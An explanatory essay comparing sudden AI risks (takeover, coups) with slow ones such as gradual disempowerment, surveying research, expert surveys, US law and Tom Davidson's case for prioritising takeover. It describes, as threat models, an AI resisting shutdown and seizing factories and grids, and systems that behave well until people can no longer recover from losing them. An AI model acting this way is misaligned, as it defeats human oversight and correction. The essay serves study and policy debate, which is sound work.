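# Whether slow, diffuse AI risks deserve less attention than sudden ones

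## Sudden and diffuse AI risks

Some researchers think that artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, an event or process that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential, whether or not everyone dies. They describe two broad ways this could happen. A sudden risk is a possible catastrophe that happens in one event or a short burst, such as AI systems seizing control from humans, a small group using AI to stage a coup, or an engineered pandemic. A diffuse risk is a possible harm that builds up through many small changes. The main example is gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces people in them, without any AI planning to seize power.

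Most research so far has focused on sudden risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, researchers have paid most attention to "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control although nobody designed them to. They have paid less attention to "passive" loss of control, in which people hand important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly.

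People disagree about whether slow, diffuse AI risks deserve less attention than sudden ones. Some argue that a sudden takeover should get priority because it could be over before anyone responds, while a slow problem leaves time to fix it. Others reply that a slow loss of control may become irreversible well before people agree that it is happening, so the extra time may not help much.

### A takeover and a handover

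*AI takeover and human disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines a sudden risk, a takeover in which AI systems actively seize power and so disempower humanity. The usual argument for taking this risk seriously is that AI systems that pursue goals would have a reason to acquire money, computing power and energy, because these help with almost any goal and more of them is usually better. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced system's goals are ones people would want. If such systems become numerous, outperform humans in many fields and already run parts of armies and economies, an attempt to seize power might succeed. Bales thinks this argument is far from decisive, and guesses that AI will not seek power without limit.

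*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) goes through the standard paperclip example step by step. Someone tells a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to make as many paperclips as it can. It acquires computing power, because that makes it better at everything else, and uses the extra ability to gain control of factories and electricity grids. When people try to switch it off, it stops them, because it couldn't make paperclips if it were off. Each gain makes the next one easier and outside intervention harder. The danger comes from the steps the AI takes to achieve the goal, which seems harmless in itself.

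*Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sketches one slow scenario without such a struggle. A financial firm installs AI trading systems that beat human traders, politicians win elections with AI advisers, and their rivals copy them. Later, a company's board tries to change direction against its AI's advice, and the share price plummets because the AI had the better business strategy. Officials find they do not understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. Media companies use AI to make content ever more addictive, and what people want begins to shift. By the time signs appear that the whole arrangement is drifting away from what is good for people, few of them can do much about it.

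Nobody in this second story rebels, and no machine deceives anyone. This matters for prevention because much safety research aims to improve alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves want. Alignment would stop the paperclip machine, but it might not stop the trading firm, the politicians and the media company, whose systems all do roughly what their owners asked.

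Bales distinguishes three meanings of "disempowerment". Domination is illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales drew these distinctions for takeovers, but they also help in understanding slow risks, because gradual disempowerment is mainly disenfranchisement. People could be comfortable and well fed throughout. Gradual disempowerment also differs from power concentration, in which a small group of people gains control over everyone else, so some humans are still in charge.

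### The six claims

The term "gradual disempowerment" comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, who set their idea against the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers commonly discuss. Their argument consists of six claims, which build on one another:

1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, are roughly aligned with human interests. They also produce wars and pollution, but under them the human population has grown, become richer and lived longer.
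2. Several things keep them that way. Some are explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice. Another is that these systems need human labour and thinking in order to run at all.
3. Systems that rely less on people, and more on increasingly powerful AI, will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may outcompete people for key roles partly because it pursues the directions it gets more ruthlessly, which could pull the systems further from human interests.
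5. Trouble in one system can spread to others, as when powerful economic actors sway a government.
6. Humans could therefore lose their influence step by step, perhaps permanently. In the extreme case they could die out.

The second claim is the least familiar, and the argument depends on it most. A government that needs clerks, soldiers and taxpayers has to keep those people reasonably willing to cooperate, regardless of its constitution. If machines do the clerical work and the fighting and generate the revenue, the government has less reason to care about the population, even if people's legal rights stay the same.

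The claims are not equally secure. The first two describe how societies have worked so far, and historians and economists can test them. The middle ones are forecasts that depend on AI becoming good enough to replace people in nearly every important role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they assume, openly or not, uninterrupted technological progress. The last claim, that the loss of influence would be permanent, does not follow from the other five. People have lost influence before and won it back, so showing that this loss would be an existential catastrophe requires a further argument that it would be permanent.

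### From whimpers to disempowerment

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts the ways humanity's prospects could end into four kinds. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a "crunch", human life continues but never reaches the far more advanced stage that Bostrom calls posthuman. In a "shriek", it reaches that stage, but in a form that realises only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation arises, then evolves gradually but irrevocably until the things we value have disappeared or survive only in tiny amounts.

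Bostrom classified badly programmed superintelligence as both a bang and a shriek, but attributed the main whimper to evolutionary competition. For example, if humanity's descendants raced to colonise space, selection would favour those who put all their resources into sending out more colonisers and none into whatever makes life worthwhile. This outcome might take a very long time to arrive, but Bostrom thought it relevant to policy now because near-term choices could set civilisation on a path towards it, and the only feasible remedy might be to avoid that path from the start.

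In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) placed the whimper much closer to the present and explained how it could happen. The argument starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help the voter work out what is true. Machine learning favours the measurable goal because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that score well. As the methods become more powerful, the score and the real aim diverge. For example, police systems reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding failures. For a while people notice such problems and correct the measures. Eventually the corrections become too complex for human reasoning, so machines take over that work too, and again optimise for something measurable. Christiano expected it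 to be unclear along the way whether things were going badly, since people would be getting richer, and thought there might be no single point at which everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

Christiano's essay also describes a sudden failure. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well while people could still recover from losing them, and stop once people could not, perhaps during a war or a serious cyberattack. Generals might find their orders ignored. This sudden failure would grow out of the gradual one, because it requires a world that has already handed a great deal over to machines. So attention to one kind of risk does not always come at the expense of the other, and slowing the handover could reduce both.

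Christiano presented both halves as what happens if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they intend, but Kulveit and colleagues later dropped that condition. 80,000 Hours stresses that, on their view, people could be disempowered even if nobody ever builds a scheming or power-seeking machine. If they are right, success in alignment research would leave part of the problem unsolved.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

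Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, drew the distinction differently. Under her "decisive" hypothesis, existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

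Decisive and accumulative catastrophes differ in their causes as well as their speed. A decisive catastrophe starts from one system that reaches nearly everywhere and whose effects all push in the same direction, while an accumulative one starts from many systems that each damage a different part of society, and the damage then interacts. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated media have ruined public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and household devices are full of security holes. Then an AI-driven cyberattack that a healthier society might have survived takes down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer believe any official source riot, governments busy with problems at home cannot coordinate, and regional conflicts become wars.

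This scenario ends in a sudden collapse, but gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, does not require one. "Accumulative" risk and "gradual disempowerment" are therefore different ideas. An accumulative catastrophe might leave the world in ruins, while a disempowered humanity might live in a rich and orderly world that it no longer controls.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected. COVID-19, for example, began as a local outbreak and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread fast and far, but much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since the world came through it.

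### Present harms and the slow path to catastrophe

The phrase "diffuse risk" covers two things that people often conflate. The first is a set of harms, already under way or close at hand, in which workers lose jobs or skills to automation and AI systems manipulate their users. The second is the slow path to existential catastrophe. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, class effects on jobs and human autonomy as "systemic risks" and loss of control as a malfunction. They also note that some of the risks they cover are already causing documented harm, while others are more uncertain but could be severe.

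A person can care a great deal about AI's present harms and doubt that there is a slow path to existential catastrophe, or the reverse. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways civilisation might fail, offers a useful test for whether a loss of human influence is existential. The loss must be extensive, and people must permanently lack any realistic means of restoring what they had. More automation alone does not meet that test.

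The same analysis distinguishes two quantities. H<sub>agency</sub> rates how much influence humans have in a given state of the world, from 0 for no meaningful agency to 1 for strong and effective influence. Q<sub>agency</sub> measures whether a loss of influence can be reversed, with a low value meaning a high estimated probability that the loss is permanent. A country under a weak dictator could have a low H<sub>agency</sub> but a high Q<sub>agency</sub> if the public can still remove him. Figures on job losses or declining skills are mostly evidence about H<sub>agency</sub>. They are evidence about Q<sub>agency</sub> only if someone shows that the loss also destroys the means of recovery, which Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. try to show in different ways.

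### Explaining neglect and justifying it

Researchers may prefer sudden risks partly because of what Bostrom called a "good-story bias" in 2002. Films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, so people overrate futures that make good stories and dismiss dull ones as far-fetched. A sudden robot uprising makes a better film than harm that builds up over thirty years of procurement decisions. But the bias favours dramatic risks, and sudden risks are not always dramatic. Bostrom's own example of a dull future was one in which humanity goes extinct without warning and no hero gets to fight back.

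Kasirzadeh notes that early work on existential risk dealt with single agents pursuing goals, which naturally leads to stories about one machine. Toby Ord, a prominent writer on the subject, explicitly defined a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". This definition excludes a slow decline, no matter how severe.

Even if all of this is true, the priority on sudden risks may still be right. People probably fear house fires more than damp because fires are vivid, but it is still sensible to deal with a fire first. A bias is a reason to re-examine a judgement, but it doesn't show which way the judgement should go. Relative neglect, where one risk gets less effort than another, is also different from absolute neglect, where a risk gets less effort than it merits. Gradual disempowerment could deserve far more work than it gets and still deserve less than takeover.

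So whether the imbalance is justified depends on the risks themselves, and most of the tests for comparing them are already in Bostrom's paper. Bostrom measures a risk by how many people it threatens, how badly it would affect them, and how probable it is. He separates "endurable" disasters, from which people can recover, from "terminal" ones, and adds that a risk matters more if our actions can greatly change its probability. For sudden and diffuse AI risks, the questions are therefore how bad each outcome would be, how likely it is, how reversible it would be, and how tractable the problem is, meaning how much of it a given amount of extra work would solve.

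80,000 Hours gives similar kinds of reasons for doubting that gradual disempowerment is pressing. Losing control to benevolent machines might not be so bad, AI that is not scheming may be very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, and perhaps nobody has a good remedy. The work may also not be urgent, because advanced AI may help people solve the problem later if they first survive everything else. Bostrom reached opposite conclusions about the urgency of two risks he called "whimpers." He thought humanity could safely leave hostile aliens to future generations, who would be the first able to do anything about them, but not evolutionary drift, which might by then be impossible to stop.

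## Who neglects which risks

AI safety researchers, AI researchers in general, lawmakers and the public differ in which risks they neglect. Safety researchers have concentrated on takeover and misuse. The public worries more about bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction. Lawmakers have passed some laws to prevent sudden catastrophes and others to address harms that are already happening. None of these groups gives gradual disempowerment much attention, although large news outlets covered it in October 2026.

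### AI safety researchers

An informal count of AI safety organisations found about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. Around 600 did technical research, and around 500 worked on policy, governance and advocacy. The count sorts the technical groups by method, so it doesn't show directly how many people work on each risk. Apart from a miscellaneous category, the largest technical categories are language model safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network). Both are useful against a takeover because they help developers find out whether a model is deceiving them. It is less obvious how they would help against gradual disempowerment.

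A rough upper estimate for gradual disempowerment is still possible. 80,000 Hours suggests four organisations where someone might do relevant research: the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (which led the work on the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper), Forethought Research, Rethink Priorities and the funder Coefficient Giving. In the 2025 count, these four have about 33 full-time safety staff between them. If all 33 worked only on gradual disempowerment, they would make up 3% of the field. The true share at these four is smaller, since Coefficient Giving also deals with many other risks.

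The 3% could still be too high or too low. 80,000 Hours does not present its list as complete, and the count misses many academics. For example, it lists 10 staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which had about 18 technical researchers. It also leaves out economists who study automation and political scientists who study democratic decline, unless they work at an AI safety organisation. Some of their research may bear on a slow loss of human influence, even if they don't know the term "gradual disempowerment".

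Advice to newcomers shows the same pattern as the staffing figures. 80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI first among its "core problems", which also include extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics. Gradual disempowerment is in a second group, "emerging priorities", alongside space governance and the moral status of digital minds. But speed can't be the only difference between the two groups, because climate change, which is slow, is a core problem, and catastrophic AI misuse, which could be very sudden, is an emerging priority.

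Part of the difference seems to be how well the problem is understood. 80,000 Hours labels its profile of gradual disempowerment "exploratory", is very uncertain how likely each scenario is, and guesses that more research is the most useful next step. It recommends backgrounds in philosophy, history, economics, sociology and political science as well as machine learning. This range of fields may explain some of the neglect, since a researcher with a computer science degree can test a model for deception and publish the result within a few months, but cannot run the same sort of experiment on an economy.

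Safety researchers have nonetheless discussed slow failure for years, though few have made it their main work. The same profile's reading list includes Christiano's 2019 essay, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* by Dan Hendrycks, and a taxonomy of "societal-scale" risks by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. Kulveit and colleagues also addressed their paper to safety researchers.

### A wider panel of specialists

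People who work on AI risk outside this community have different worries. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 people in 37 countries who identify, assess or address harms from AI, including policy advisers, governance specialists and technical researchers. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025.

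For each of 24 risks, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. This is a much lower bar than an existential catastrophe. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, the five most severe risks were:

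| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competitive races between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The panel's experts, who are specialists in a broad sense, don't neglect diffuse harms. The panel rated power centralisation and false information, which mostly build up over time, almost as severe as weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities, which would often cause sudden harm. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% picked weapons and cyberattacks, 23.5% power centralisation, 22.1% disinformation, and 21.6% the loss of a shared sense of reality.

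None of these is quite gradual disempowerment, though. In power centralisation, the people who own the AI are still in charge. Overreliance on AI comes closer, and the panel ranked it eighth of 24 as a top concern but twentieth by severity. This may be because each expert rated severity only for risks they knew well but could choose top concerns from the whole list, so non-specialists may have overrated overreliance. Or the experts may have cared about something the severity scale didn't measure, as Saeri and colleagues also suggest.

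The scale seems to favour sudden risks. An expert who was certain that humans would lose most of their influence by 2060 could still give a low rating for harm before late 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that people may find it easier to picture the thresholds for security harms than for gradual social and economic shifts. The panel may also have been too pessimistic overall, because people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than other experts, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Such pessimism would affect the percentages more clearly than the ranking.

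The experts also rated each risk assuming that governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell by about 10 percentage points to 12%, and from AI misalignment by about 8 points to 9%. Five risks stayed above 10%. Two were dangerous capabilities and weapons, and the other three, which are mostly diffuse, were power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. These results don't show that diffuse risks are harder to reduce, because a risk that starts at 22% has further to fall than one that starts at 13%, and the survey had no question about which remedies would work.

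Saeri and colleagues think that some of these risks persist because of market structure and the way AI distributes wealth and power. In their view, these are matters for competition policy, labour protection and governance, and safety teams inside AI companies cannot fix them. If so, such teams are not necessarily wrong to spend little time on them. It would be worrying, though, if safety teams and governments each left the problem to the other.

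### How the law defines a catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, shows how lawmakers have handled the question so far. It covers companies that train "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, contains the definition of that risk. The harm must pass three tests:

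1. The model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
2. The harm must arise from a "single incident".
3. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft.

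Gradual disempowerment meets none of the three conditions. Suppose that over twenty years AI systems take over a country's banks, ministries and newspapers, until voters and workers have no real influence left. This could happen without deaths or property damage, no single incident would cause it, and the systems might never commit a crime or escape anyone's control. The statute also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, so a federal agency that lawfully handed its decisions to AI would be outside the definition even if the three conditions were met.

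The definition also affects what companies have to do, because AGORA's text defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The law therefore gives a company no reason to include slow harms in its framework. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but it doesn't have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

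The single-incident rule has practical advantages. SB 53 requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. That deadline works for a stolen model or a cyberattack, but nobody could say on which day a company discovered that people were losing influence over the economy. A narrow definition also makes it easier to say which company was responsible. Because the law is about incidents, and slow risks don't consist of incidents, its wording doesn't prove that legislators considered slow risks and dismissed them.

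SB 53 omits many present harms too. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". CalMatters (2025), a Californian news organisation, notes that the law does not cover the systems governments use to score people, even though a bad score can lead to a fraud accusation or the loss of public services. This kind of scoring is a fairly good small-scale example of an official decision that the person affected can't easily influence.

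According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares state laws with a draft federal law, the Great American AI Act. It finds that the state laws it examined require the harm to come from a single incident and the federal draft does not. A thousand small AI-assisted thefts might therefore add up to a catastrophe under the draft, even if each would be too small to count in California. The draft still measures harm in deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so it could cover some harms that accumulate, but not a loss of influence that caused none of these.

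### Congress and the pull of events

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies.

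All of this assumes that the danger is in a particular model and that a competent evaluator could find it. That is reasonable for a takeover or a bioweapon, but mostly not for gradual disempowerment, because each model might pass every test and the harm would come from millions of organisations choosing to use these models.

One part of the SAFE AI Act could also matter for slow risks, because it would let a federal AI standards body limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. This power would not directly stop a bank or ministry from replacing its staff with AI, but slower progress in AI would give society more time to adapt. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

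Campaigners have put catastrophic risk first as well. In September 2026 a coalition asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits of advanced AI. Its letter, ARI (2026), calls these the minimum for a federal law and mentions child safety on chatbots among "other important measures" that deserve attention. The signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies, groups one might have expected to put consumers and children first. But the letter was about frontier AI, so it is only weak evidence of how these groups rank the risks in general.

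Recent events help to explain the order. The letter cites that summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, along with accounts by whistleblowers. Earlier in the year, the AI company Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate after that announcement, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had dismissed such concerns for months. By October, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee was backing a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

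Gradual disempowerment seems unlikely to produce a similar week, because politicians respond to events and a slow risk produces few events clearly tied to it. A kill switch also has no obvious use against gradual disempowerment, since a country that depends on AI to pay pensions and run hospitals can't just turn the AI off.

### Laws on present harms

Lawmakers have addressed some diffuse harms. State laws already regulate commercial chatbots and companion bots, which simulate a friend or partner. In *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, the law firm DLA Piper expects many of these laws to survive the federal draft, which also contains provisions on education, the workforce and fraud. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a story carried by ArcaMax that existing state laws do far more for child safety and consumer protection than the draft would.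 Other federal bills are similarly specific. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists one that would ban using AI to impersonate someone with intent to defraud, and another that would make federal officials disclose AI-generated content in their publications.

These laws protect someone identifiable, such as a child with a chatbot or a pensioner who gets a fake phone call. They may also help a little with the longer-term problem, since people who can tell what is real are better able to resist manipulation. But a state could have excellent rules on companion bots and still stop needing its citizens' work or taxes.

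### AI researchers at large

The best-known survey of AI researchers doesn't distinguish between sudden and slow risks. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results of this survey, which Grace and colleagues gave to 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. One of several versions of the extinction question asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

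The survey's 5% figure covers both human extinction and a permanent loss of influence, though people often quote it as the chance that AI kills everyone. A researcher who feared a robot war and one who feared a slow, permanent loss of influence could both have answered 10%, so the figure doesn't show which risk AI researchers neglect. It is also three years old, and AI has become far more capable since.

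A newer survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that those least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Reading the research may make people more concerned, or people who are already concerned may be more likely to read it. Most of that research is about sudden risks, so in either case AI researchers would know more about takeover than about gradual disempowerment.

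The results of such surveys also depend heavily on who takes part. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly reworded version of the same question, and their mean answer was 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* acknowledges that these attendees had chosen to come.

### The public and the distraction hypothesis

Critics of existential-risk research often claim that talk of doomsday distracts people from the harms AI is already causing. If so, attention to sudden risks comes at the expense of at least some diffuse ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons,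 and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI as an existential threat, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

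Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses. They expected the two kinds of harm to have roughly the same impact if they happened, which is strange because existential harms include human extinction. Perhaps many people do not take the word "existential" literally, or find it hard to rate extinction on a ten-point scale.

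The doomsday headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A real distraction effect should have appeared again in the larger third experiment. The difference there was small, in the opposite direction, and well within the range of chance.

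This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public care less about bias or jobs, but weaker evidence about attention in general. Participants read five headlines and answered straight away, whereas real coverage goes on for years. More importantly, people can worry about two things at once, but researchers' time, foundations' grants and committees' hearings are limited. A doctoral student who spends four years on interpretability cannot spend those years on labour policy. The distraction hypothesis could therefore be true of the people who decide what gets done, even if it is false of the public.

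Hoes and Gilardi also compared existential risks with immediate ones, but gradual disempowerment has features of both. It is speculative and mostly in the future, like the existential risks in the study, but its early stages would look like the job losses and misinformation that people already worry about. So public concern about these harms is not evidence that people have thought about where they might lead.

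### Press coverage

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) brought gradual disempowerment to a mass audience in October. The headline, which includes the claim that the scenario "may be the hardest to stop", is written for readers who don't know about it. The article's author, Shaun Raviv, was on a fellowship from a nonprofit that supports journalism about AI, so the article may be weaker evidence of demand from ordinary readers than its publication by a large outlet would suggest.

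Other outlets picked it up within a day. *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026), an article on the technology site Futurism, quotes Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates the role of robots in the workplace. Chooi puts gradual disempowerment "on the very top of my list" and thinks many people feel powerless because solving it would take the whole of society. Landymore illustrates the idea with students who let a chatbot think for them and hikers who got stranded on a mountain after following an AI's route. These examples are easy to grasp, but they are about individuals who trust a machine too much. Kulveit and colleagues were more concerned with what happens to institutions that no longer need people, which could happen even if no individual relied too much on AI.

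The table compares the groups.

| Audience | Sudden catastrophe | Present diffuse harms | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | Main focus | Less attention | Very few staff, perhaps 3% or less |
| Wider panel of specialists (Saeri and colleagues) | High concern | High concern | Nearest item, overreliance, came 8th of 24 as a concern and 20th by severity |
| US lawmakers | Frontier AI laws in three states and three federal bills | State chatbot laws and federal bills on fraud | Outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk |
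| AI researchers at large | Median of 5% in 2023, combined with permanent disempowerment | Not part of that question | Not separated from extinction |
| The public (Hoes and Gilardi) | Lower concern | Higher concern | Not tested separately |

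## The case for putting sudden risks first

Some researchers know the arguments about gradual disempowerment well and still think sudden risks should come first. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives the fullest set of reasons. Davidson, who works on AI-enabled coups, wrote these notes after spending a couple of days on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He calls them very rough, but people who had worked on the paper answered at length, so the exchange shows fairly well where the two sides disagree.

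### The argument for postponing

Davidson's main argument is about timing:

1. By the time the danger of an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond.
2. Powerful AIs or people will be pushing hard to bring it about, so resistance may fail.
3. Gradual disempowerment happens more slowly. People will understand it much better once it starts, and can then respond far more effectively than they could today.
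4. They could also use powerful AI to help, because the scenario usually involves mild misalignment and no deliberate sabotage.
5. In the extreme case where everyone is losing power, everyone will have a very strong incentive to fix the problem.
6. So work on takeovers and coups is urgent, and work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

This is an argument for postponing work on a risk deliberately, until more is known or better tools exist. Someone can accept it and still think the risk is serious. When critics pressed him, Davidson agreed that gradual disempowerment will be worth focusing on while it is happening, and doubted only that it is worth focusing on in advance.

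Research on slow risks may benefit from waiting, but research on how to prevent a sudden event, such as a coup, has to start before the event happens. A researcher who studies now how governments will treat citizens whose work they no longer need has to guess what the AI systems, tax laws and political parties will look like. In ten years, she may be able to measure some of this.

The second premise is that a slow risk may have no opponent to defeat. People who plan a coup hide the plan and fight anyone who tries to stop it, whereas nobody plans gradual disempowerment. But a slow process can have defenders too. When Davidson tried to build the best case for the other side, he imagined a world in which people take warnings as attacks on their status, and AI companies stop selling systems that would make them look bad by telling the truth. He found this scenario coherent but thought such large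 changes were unlikely.

The third premise depends on when gradual disempowerment starts. One of Kulveit's co-authors replied to Davidson that its dynamics are already under way, citing the AI arms race as an example. If that is right, Davidson's own rule suggests that some of the work should begin now. He could answer that today's early signs are too faint for researchers to learn much from them, but that argument would rest on the available evidence rather than on how slowly the risk develops.

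### The ten-to-one estimate

Davidson also thinks the purest form of gradual disempowerment, in which all humans lose power even though people have solved technical alignment, is possible but unlikely. He guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than "extreme power concentration or misalignment-caused catastrophe", but gives no calculation. It is unclear whether he means each of these two outcomes or both together.

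For a scenario to fall on the unlikely side of Davidson's tenfold comparison, AI must be aligned and every human must lose power, including presidents and the heads of AI companies. The likelier side includes some slow scenarios, so the comparison does not mean that slow risks are ten times less likely than sudden ones. In one slow scenario that Davidson takes seriously, elites let markets, competition and cultural change run their course until nobody else has any influence. He stresses that this differs from a power grab because nobody has to seek power explicitly. It would still count as extreme power concentration, though it might feel much like gradual disempowerment to the billions of people who lost their influence.

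The estimate rests mainly on how Davidson expects the people who lead in AI to behave. A few countries and companies are ahead, and he thinks dozens of people control them. If alignment is solved, these people can have truthful, superintelligent assistants that warn them when they are heading for catastrophe. He finds it hard to see why they would compete until they had all lost control, since they are few, deal with each other repeatedly, and can use AI to help them reach agreements. He also expects human owners of capital to keep their income and much of their influence.

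Kulveit disputed this picture of who is in charge. He argued that someone who nominally heads a state or a large company is often more like its servant, and that formal power can outlast real power. His example was Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from organisations that have collected customs since about the 13th century. The king once had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the money. Officials now collect them in his name, but he has no say over them and can't spend the money.

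Another participant in the discussion pointed out that British kings did not lose their power smoothly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, opponents overthrew James II, and the American colonies broke away by force. After the French executed Louis XVI, Britain's monarchs gave up the rest of their power more or less peacefully. On this reading, the closest AI equivalent would be a violent takeover of some countries followed by the surrender of others. The history supports Kulveit's point that rulers can keep their titles after losing their power, but it is poor evidence that they lose that power without a fight.

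One of the paper's co-authors made the simpler objection that leaders may not care enough about the distant future. A leader might accept a deal to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let an AI do as it pleases afterwards. Others would then feel pressure to take similar deals to keep up. Davidson replied that this seemed to involve misalignment, since otherwise the leader could hand over to an AI that represented human interests. The co-author denied this, because in his scenario the AI works as intended and people cause the loss by choosing short-term gains.

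### Why middling alignment may not last

Davidson thinks the most distinctive version of gradual disempowerment requires AI to remain somewhat misaligned for years. If AI is badly misaligned, it will seek power, and the danger is an ordinary takeover. He thinks the gradual scenario fails if AI is very well aligned.

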